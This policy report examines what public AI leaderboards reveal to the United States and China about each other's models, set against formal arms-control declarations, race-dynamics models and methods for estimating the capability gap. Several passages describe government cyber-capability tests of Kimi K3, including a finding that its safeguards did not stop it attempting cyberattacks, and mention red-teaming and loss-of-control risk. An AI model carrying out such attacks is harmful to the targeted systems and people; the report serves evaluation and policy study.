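# What public AI leaderboards tell the United States and China about each other's AI capabilities

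## Who publishes AI test results, and how this differs from a declaration between states

A public AI leaderboard is a ranking of AI models, open to anyone, by how well they do on tests or how often people prefer their answers. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score many models. ExploitBench, for example, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all publish scores for both American and Chinese models, often within days of a model's release, though no treaty requires them to. What a government can learn this way can be called informal transparency, meaning knowledge of a rival's capabilities that comes from public sources and that no state has committed to provide. The formal counterpart, used in arms control, is the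 declaration, a statement of agreed content that one state formally gives another and is accountable for.

This report covers the United States and China because they produce the most leading models. Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The two countries are also rivals in AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) from China and publish the results.

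### Kimi K3 in the public record

Kimi K3 is a useful example of who publishes AI test results because most of the main publishers had covered it within two weeks of its release. Moonshot AI, a privately funded Beijing startup, released the model on 16 July 2026 and published the first scores the same day. Scores published by a model's own developer are called self-reported scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's comparison. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot was not only boasting, since it included benchmarks that K3 did not win and conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

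The footnotes to that post are more informative than the scores. Moonshot ran K3 at its highest reasoning setting throughout. For tasks where a model writes and runs code, a tester needs a harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and a computer. Moonshot often used its own harness for K3, and Anthropic's or OpenAI's for those companies' models. It copied some rivals' scores from their developers' announcements and others from public leaderboards. On one long coding benchmark, it recalibrated the tasks that involve graphics chips to suit the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Moonshot discloses all of these choices, but it made them itself, and another tester could reasonably have chosen differently.

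At first, outsiders could reach K3 only through Moonshot's apps and its paid programming interface. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that on 27 July the company put the model's weights on the sharing site Hugging Face, together with a detailed technical report. The weights are the numbers that training has set inside the model, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Their release made K3 an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run, unlike Claude Fable 5. In practice, not everyone can run K3, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors, but a government can easily find that many. It can then test the model on its own machines for as long as it likes, without Moonshot's permission or knowledge.

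Arena instead measures preference. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company funded by venture capital and by selling evaluations to AI developers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that on Arena's web development leaderboard, developers compare two models' results for the same task and pick the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model gains points by beating others, and gains more for beating strong ones. K3 entered at the top with a preliminary 1,679. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 of every 100 comparisons, so the lead was real, but K3 would still have lost to Fable 5 quite often. Arena's strength is speed,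 and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) could report the result the day after the launch.

By the same day, 17 July, K3 also had a score from Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm that earns its money from subscriptions and private benchmarking work. The firm's main public product is the Intelligence Index, a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. K3 scored 57, which placed it third on the index, based on nine tests that the firm ran itself. One of these, AA-Briefcase, gives models long office tasks. It is a held-out benchmark, meaning that Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them.

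An index score applies to a particular version of the index, which is easy to forget when the score is quoted without the version. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed K3 at 44. The model had not got any worse since its weights became public in July, but Artificial Analysis had revised the index, which by then combined ten tests, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The July score of one country's model therefore can't be used with the October score of the other's to compare the two countries.

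Epoch AI publishes a different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch is a nonprofit research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants, but AI companies have paid for particular projects, including OpenAI for work on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics. The ECI draws on more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page. Epoch sets the scale using two older models, with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also publishes a margin of error for its scores, while news reports of Arena's headline rankings tend to leave the margin out. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scores 145 on the ECI, with a range from about 143 to 147.

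An index of this sort can't place a model until results on several benchmarks are available, and Zvi Mowshowitz had only a "preliminary unofficial" ECI figure to work with in *On Kimi K3*. Results from single tests come out sooner, so The Decoder could compare Arena's rating for K3 with Epoch's result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the model solved about 39 percent of the problems. The article pairs the two because K3 came first in the world at building web pages but was well behind at research-level mathematics.

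Stanford is the slowest publisher. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, with support from outside sponsors, produces the AI Index, an annual survey of the whole field. The 2026 edition was published in April and ran to 423 pages. K3 came out three months too late to be included and will presumably have to wait for the 2027 edition, by which time several newer models will have overtaken it. The AI Index also collects more data than it produces. It relies on Arena's scores to compare American and Chinese models, as The Next Web's summary shows, so agreement between the two sources counts as only one piece of evidence.

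Governments also publish test results. On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release and before its weights were out, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Taxpayers fund both bodies, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The assessment covers only K3's ability to attack computers. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work, which scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the last and most serious stage of an attack, where the attacker can run any code on the target; the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers also ran K3 on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and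 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

In the joint test, the testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do. Leaderboards that test what the public can buy don't have this access. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their usual tests on it, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the others. CAISI has tested more broadly on other occasions, using 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, for its September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That report was published with a comment from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that American AI dominates. CAISI describes its measurements in some detail, but it belongs to one of the two rivals.

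The pattern has continued since, but faster. Moonshot announced K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, and on the same day *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) quoted both the company's own benchmarks and a score of 55 from Artificial Analysis.

### Gap and lag

People who use these scores to compare the two countries do it in one of two ways. One is to state the gap, meaning the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model. The AI Index gives an example from March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena's leaderboard with 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, a gap of 39 points. A gap has meaning only on its own scale, so 39 Elo points, 39 points on the ECI and 39 percent of a set of mathematics problems can't be compared with one another.

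The other way is to convert the difference into time. The backward-looking lag is how many months ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. OpenAI's o4-mini, from 16 April 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from 6 November 2025, have almost exactly the same ECI, about 145, so Kimi K2 Thinking was a little under seven months behind on that index. Officials and journalists probably prefer a lag in months because it is easier to grasp than a gap in points and can be compared across benchmarks. The forward-looking lag, which is how many months the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, is arguably closer to what a government wants to know, but it has to be forecast because leaderboards don't show it.

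### What a declaration is

A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces rival states' uncertainty about each other, such as exchanging information or giving notice of planned actions. The idea became popular during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) mentions direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, rules for how hostile navies behave near each other, and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. Such measures can be formal or informal, and they can be taken by a state acting alone or by non-state bodies.

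Their paper records a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The participants looked for confidence-building measures suited to large general-purpose AI models. They identified crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, model documentation, marks that show where content came from, joint exercises (including joint attempts to make a model misbehave), and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. The documentation on this 2023 list included model cards, transparency cards and system cards, in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its risks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card on Hugging Face, with its table of benchmarks and notes on test settings, is a document of this type. Under the workshop's broad definition, a good part of what the public knows about K3 could count as a confidence-building measure,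 even if Moonshot published it to win customers.

Shoker and colleagues had reasons for choosing such a broad scope. They observe that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that demand much openness about national capabilities. Voluntary measures avoid the bargaining that a treaty needs, and they can start small and grow into formal rules later. Shoker and colleagues also count it as an advantage that these measures are easy to discard, though a government that had come to depend on one might disagree. The institutions named on the paper are AI companies, universities and research centres from the United States and Britain. None is Chinese, although some participants chose to stay anonymous.

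A declaration is one of the more formal confidence-building measures. Under the European treaty of 1990, for example, each party told the others every December how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters it would hold on 1 January, and where. The treaty defined each category, down to the minimum weight of a tank and the calibre of its gun. Because a declaration can be false, the treaty provided separately for inspections to verify it. AI has no settled equivalent, but by analogy a declaration might list a state's most capable models, their results on tests that both sides had chosen, and the test conditions.

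Unlike K3's place on a leaderboard, a declaration between states would come with an author who answers for it, agreed content, a duty to report, a schedule, and a right to ask questions.

Moonshot reported K3's launch scores itself, and a testing firm reported its index scores. The nearest thing to an official Chinese statement is a Beijing Municipal Government notice, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, which passes on news about the model and attributes the plans for its release to the company. If one of the scores had turned out to be wrong, Moonshot would have been embarrassed, but China would not have broken a promise. In a declaration between states, one government is responsible to the other for a false entry.

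No agreement sets the content of the footnotes in Moonshot's post. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, Moonshot gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 percent and ranks it just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gives it 67 percent and, Franzen reports, ranks it first. Neither score is necessarily wrong, because the harness and settings can easily change a score by that much. But two governments that wanted to rely on such a score would have to agree on the harness and settings beforehand, much as the European treaty defined what counted as a tank.

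Nobody was required to publish anything about K3. Moonshot chose to because it had a product to sell, but a developer with a different business, or with a model it would rather not discuss, can keep quiet. Voluntary disclosure can also shrink. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to The Next Web's summary of the AI Index. If there were a duty to report, failing to do so would at least be a breach that the other side could point to.

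New leaderboard scores arrive in a burst when a company releases a model, then stop until the next release. Six months without new scores may mean that a country's developers have made no progress, or that they have made progress but not released it. The parties to the European treaty, by contrast, reported every December whether or not they had anything new, which made one year's figures comparable with the last.

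Readers who notice an error on Epoch AI's page for Kimi K2 can submit a form, but Epoch says its staff may not be able to respond to every submission, which is reasonable for a nonprofit. Under the European treaty, any party could raise a doubt about another's compliance in the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body in Vienna, and expect the other party to be present.

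## Four views on whether public scores are enough

Few writers have directly asked whether the United States and China need anything beyond the public record. But the literature on AI races, arms control and the official dialogue between the two countries offers four answers: that public scores are enough, that states should make formal declarations, that governments should exchange testing methods and incident warnings before scores, and that public rankings make the rivalry worse. Nobody seems to have argued outright that public scores are enough, so the argument for that view is reconstructed from writers who support parts of it.

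### Public scores suffice

Leaderboards provide information much faster than governments do. Kimi K3 had an independent score within a day of its release. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. By May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one, the two sides had gone about two years without formal talks on AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A yearly declaration would be better, but still slow. If China had filed one in June 2026, it would have left out both K3 and K3.1 Pro, and the next would not have been due until the following summer.

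Officials may also have little to add to public scores. Shoker and colleagues observe that diplomacy often lags behind the technology, and that policymakers who don't know what capabilities exist in their own country may struggle to give other countries assurances about them. A ministry that had to declare its country's AI capabilities would probably start by asking companies for their benchmark results, many of which are already public.

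Public scores cost governments little because companies and donors pay for most of the testing, and parties with different interests check the results. A government that distrusts Moonshot's figures can compare them with those of Artificial Analysis, Arena and Epoch AI, or run its own tests. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that American and British government testers found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. An arms-control inspector would want this kind of information about a rival's system, and the testers got it without a treaty with Beijing.

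All this helps only if knowing a rival's capabilities makes a country calmer. Shoker and colleagues think that access to accurate information generally promotes stability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the atomic bomb as an example of the risks of not knowing a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The government put speed first, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

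Emery-Xu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of such a race. Two states compete to develop a powerful but dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner puts the technology to use, which goes well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Each state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between them. The chance that state 1 wins is

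e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts. A state that is half a point ahead in performance wins about 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1, but more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

The model covers three cases, in which neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or each knows both states' capabilities. Public knowledge makes states compete less if they are far apart, but cut back on safety to win if they are close. It leads to less risk than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. This result is the nearest thing in the literature to a formal argument for leaderboards.

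Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that the winner of the AI race takes all. It argues that AI models are rapidly becoming interchangeable goods, and in 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each new generation of language models seems to be. In the public setting of their race model, states know each other's capabilities exactly, whereas leaderboards show only how well particular models did on particular tests.

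### States should declare

Companies decide most of what goes into the public record, but governments have recently begun to influence it too. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). China may be moving in the same direction. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review they must pass before release, and keep the most sensitive models in China. That would leave less public information about the models a rival most wants to assess.

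Public scores also create no obligations for anyone, whereas a false entry in a declaration would at least be a breach. Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do, and that outsiders find it hard to verify the documents in which developers describe those models.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, worries that an AI system's erroneous warning or unintended cyber operation could cause a crisis if the other country takes it for a deliberate attack. That country might have little time and little information to tell the difference. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), therefore argues for emergency contacts, but the risk also supports the case for declarations. The other government could tell a president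 whether an intrusion was an accident, which a benchmark score can't show, and its answer would be more useful if it had already declared which systems it runs and what they are for.

States should give each other formal statements with agreed content if three things are true: the public record has gaps that companies and governments control, no one is accountable to a foreign state for what the record contains, and a crisis requires someone who is accountable.

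The most detailed version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They mainly propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train a model. An appendix describes how the two countries might reach such a treaty in stages.

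The path begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state. They would promise, among other things, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Next, each government would send the other a confidential annual disclosure about its "high-consequence" AI systems. It would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. The governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Verified limits on training would come only after that.

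Scher and colleagues want the disclosures and notices to keep either country from misreading a rapid advance in AI as a sign of imminent aggression. Leaderboards are poorly suited to this because a model has to exist before anyone can rank it. But the appendix presents the stages as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, so Scher and colleagues count as supporters of declarations only with that qualification.

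Their draft treaty addresses the complaint that diplomacy is slow. A party with a concern about another's compliance would be entitled to an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Technical experts could change definitions and methods without a full amendment, though an executive council could veto their changes.

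However, a deadline doesn't guarantee that either government will communicate. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused to answer a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report one explanation, that the Chinese military saw such transparency as a disadvantage. Confidential disclosures are also hard to check, at least until the two sides agree on inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that their own verification measures could leak sensitive information.

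### Exchange testing methods and warnings before scores

Two governments that test the same model in different ways will get different scores, as Moonshot and Artificial Analysis did for K3.1 Pro, so it makes some sense for them to compare methods first. Methods are also easier to share. Shoker and colleagues note that safety research and performance research are largely separate, so states can cooperate on safety while guarding their performance research. A state could describe its baseline tests without describing its models. If even that would reveal too much, it could publish which capabilities need special approval, or just name the officials who grant it.

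The other premises are political. Both countries have reason to fear a terrorist or criminal with a powerful model, wherever the model comes from, and attempts to trade concessions have gone badly. The conclusion is that governments should begin with how to test for extreme risks and how to warn each other of accidents, and leave scores and limits for later.

Scott Singer made this case in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on the eve of the May summit. He blames the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Singer rejects trading chips for safety commitments and calls a grand bargain neither realistic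 nor desirable. He argues that by 2026 China had begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab had run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

Singer thinks the two sides could start with how to organise red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under this proposal, neither side would explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. Sharing test methods can be risky because a good test of whether a model can help to make a pathogen contains some knowledge of how to make one.

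In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution two months after the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for even less bargaining. They recommend that technical experts from government agencies meet often to share what they know about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They take from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its tests or safeguards conditional on the other adopting them. They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-weight models off the agenda.

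MacCarthy and Schonander compare this with two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, for example on AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. They think McGuire and Triolo expect too much of the dialogue's next phase. They see a better precedent in the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each side had its own reasons for the policy, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

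Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. She would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller system for crises. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who also favours exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but only reciprocally. Cai says China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Cai also wants to keep AI security from becoming an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

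Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua's CISS, would build on the nuclear statement by including other nuclear powers and developing more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. He views the Geneva meeting more favorably than Singer does, describing it as a cautious but meaningful step in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026).

Unofficial talks suggest that the modest approach can last. Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of dialogue since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The latest, in Munich in February 2026, brought together more than 40 people and dealt partly with what the two sides mean by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes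 the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The participants were still clarifying basic terms in the fourteenth round, which can be read as a sign of patience or of slow progress.

The Center for American Progress considers it too slow. Ahead of the government talks planned for September 2026, it proposed an AI "red phone", a shared definition of a genuine security threat, and a regular working group on testing and restrictions. It presented these as steps towards "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing AI development. A post by the state broadcaster China Central Television had also asked for genuine threats to be distinguished from mere technological competition, on the condition that the United States first prove that its rules work on its own companies. These proposals all came before the agreements of September and November 2026.

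The approach could also leave two governments not knowing how capable each other's best models are, even if they shared every testing method they have. They would have to learn that from leaderboards, spies or a declaration. Supporters of the approach may not mind this gap.

### Public rankings feed the rivalry

On this view, leaderboards turn a complicated comparison into a contest with a winner. If politicians and the press already see AI as a race, they will read each new model as a win or a loss, so more frequent scores will cause alarm more often. The country that seems to be losing will feel pressure to speed up, to restrict its rival, or both, and its rival will see this and respond.

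The writers closest to this position mostly blame the story of a race, not the leaderboards, so this report has partly reconstructed the argument connecting the two. Xiao comes closest to making that connection herself. She writes that after the release of Kimi K3, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close Chinese open-weight models had come. Washington then debated whether Chinese firms had copied American models by training on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards.

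Before K3 appeared, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* described three harms of the race story. It hides how far AI in both countries depends on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source software. It rewards speed over safety. It also amplifies mistrust, so that each side interprets even the other's precautions as offensive moves. Xiao's *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026) adds that the story weakens the incentive to share information about risks. If so, following the scores more closely could make each side less willing to share information with the other, even though the scores are supposed to provide transparency.

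Talk of an AI race is common on the American side. At a July 2025 event covered in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), President Trump said, "America is going to win it." American critics have two main complaints. Lawfare objects that a race needs a finish line, and AI has no equivalent of the flag on the Moon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story distorts debates about AI policy in both countries and undermines cooperation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on the "open secret" that attaching the word China to anything in Washington gets it done. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) has a mild version of the worry, cautioning that decision-makers pay so much attention to fast-moving developments that they may miss slower ones.

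The theory behind this position predates the leaderboards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed a race in which the team with the higher performance always wins, a model that Emery-Xu and colleagues later generalised. If capabilities are public, the leading team chooses as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to undercut it. That safety level equals the lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.25 ahead takes a 75 percent risk of disaster, while a leader who is 1 or more ahead takes none.

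For two such teams at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. They call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information. With half the enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, however, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything. Reducing hostility may therefore matter more than hiding the scores.

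*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' positions in a simulated race affected their behavior, and that unsafe development appealed to them when it offered a chance to catch up. A leaderboard can show a country that it is behind, so the finding seems to apply to leaderboards too. But it comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and the paper recommends more transparency, as well as monitoring and credible commitments to safety.

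Officials in a real race might also take large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country acting on this fear may start a race its rival had not planned to enter. Racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in every area, changes what the rival thinks it can gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found little sign in China's public rhetoric or investments that the country was racing for AGI.

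None of this justifies closing the leaderboards. Private firms run them, other firms would replace them, and governments would keep testing models in secret. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to control what the teams know, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Xiao asks people to change how they talk about the results and to separate managing risks from competing over capabilities.

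### Which views are compatible

Someone can consistently believe both that public scores are enough to compare capabilities and that governments should exchange testing methods. MacCarthy and Schonander's programme requires no official scores. Xiao makes the complaint about the race story and also proposes technical exchange. These fit together well because working groups on testing give officials something to discuss besides who is ahead.

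Technical exchange and declarations can be done in sequence. Scher and colleagues put information sharing and verification research before the yearly disclosures they propose. The disagreement is about how far the process should go. MacCarthy and Schonander say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms, though they allow that the dialogue might eventually include red lines.

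A person who fears rankings could also accept declarations if they were confidential, as the disclosures that Scher and colleagues describe would be. If governments published them, they would become another public ranking, with official backing.

The two real conflicts among these views both involve the claim that public scores are enough. That claim contradicts the case for declarations, which rests on gaps in the public record, although supporters of declarations can still use leaderboards for whatever the record covers. It also conflicts with the view that rankings feed the rivalry, because supporters of public scores expect knowledge to calm governments, while critics of rankings expect it to alarm them.

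### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement turns on four matters that evidence can help to settle.

In the race models, publicity is more dangerous the narrower the gap between the two countries. Estimates of China's lag behind the United States run from around six months, in Scher and colleagues, to roughly two years, a figure Cheung and Wang attribute to leading Chinese AI founders. If the methods disagree by that much, the public record is less conclusive than it seems, and a government can pick the figure that suits its policy.

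The case for relying on public scores depends on developers reporting fairly, or at least on outsiders catching them when they don't. If models do well because their developers trained them on the test questions, many leaderboards could repeat the same error. Agreed testing methods would then be more useful, as would a declaration whose author was accountable for mistakes.

The case for declarations is a good deal stronger if either country keeps much better models to itself, because leaderboards compare only released models. If companies release their best models within weeks, a declaration would mostly repeat what Artificial Analysis already publishes.

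A government that sees a small gap in the figures might conclude that it can't win outright and should talk, or it might become alarmed and respond with sanctions and more computing power. At a public event on 8 September 2026, Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause."

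## How far behind American models Chinese models are, and why the estimates differ

In 2026 analysts have estimated that the best Chinese models are anywhere from a couple of weeks to about eight months behind the best American ones. Most of them used test results, and several used results for the same model, so they disagree less about how the models performed than about how to convert that performance into a number of months. An analyst has to choose which models to compare, a scale for scoring them, and a rule for converting a difference in scores into months. Any of these choices can change the estimate by a month or more.

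### Votes and Elo ratings

The Elo formula behind Arena's ratings converts the difference *d* between two models' ratings into the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91 percent of the time.

Stanford's AI Index used these ratings to put the gap between the two countries at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's best model 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower rating, so the Index appears to have simply divided the difference by that rating.

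Under the formula, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer Claude's answer about 56 times in 100. The 2.7 percent has no fixed meaning, because the Elo scale has no true zero. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every rating without changing any expected win rate. The two ratings would then be 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 1.6 percent. Temperatures have the same problem, since a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is 100 percent in Celsius but only 36 percent in Fahrenheit, where it goes from 50 °F to 68 °F.

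The "2.7 percent" figure comes from people voting on whatever they happened to ask, so it doesn't show how the two models compare on hard problems. If both models answer everyday questions well, the votes will split almost evenly even when one model is much better at research mathematics. The votes also don't support the conclusion, which many readers probably draw, that the Chinese model can do about 97 percent of what the American one can.

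Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had been 9 percent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October and also called it the lowest on record. The June and October figures can be read as one series only if both come from the same scale.

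Even on a test scored from 0 to 100, where zero is meaningful, the gap as a percentage of the leader's score shrinks as models approach the top. Suppose the leader solves 60 percent of the tasks and the follower 50 percent, a shortfall of 17 percent. A year later the leader solves 96 percent and the follower 94 percent, and the shortfall is only 2 percent. But the leader's odds of solving a task, meaning its successes divided by its failures, are still about one and a half times the follower's. The test has become too easy to separate the two models, and someone who saw only the 2 percent shortfall would think the gap had almost closed.

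### Item response theory

CAISI gets around this problem by estimating how hard each task is. Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, because a right answer to a question that most students get wrong is better evidence of ability than a right answer to an easy one. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. The probability *p* that a model of capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

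*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The formula for this chance is the Elo formula in different units, with tasks as the opponents instead of other models.

CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then put the capabilities on an Elo-like scale, where a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

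DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 solves a type of task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, and if V4 solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60 percent of the time. The difference matters less on tasks V4 already solves 90 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 has very little room to do better. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true factor could easily be 11 or 18.

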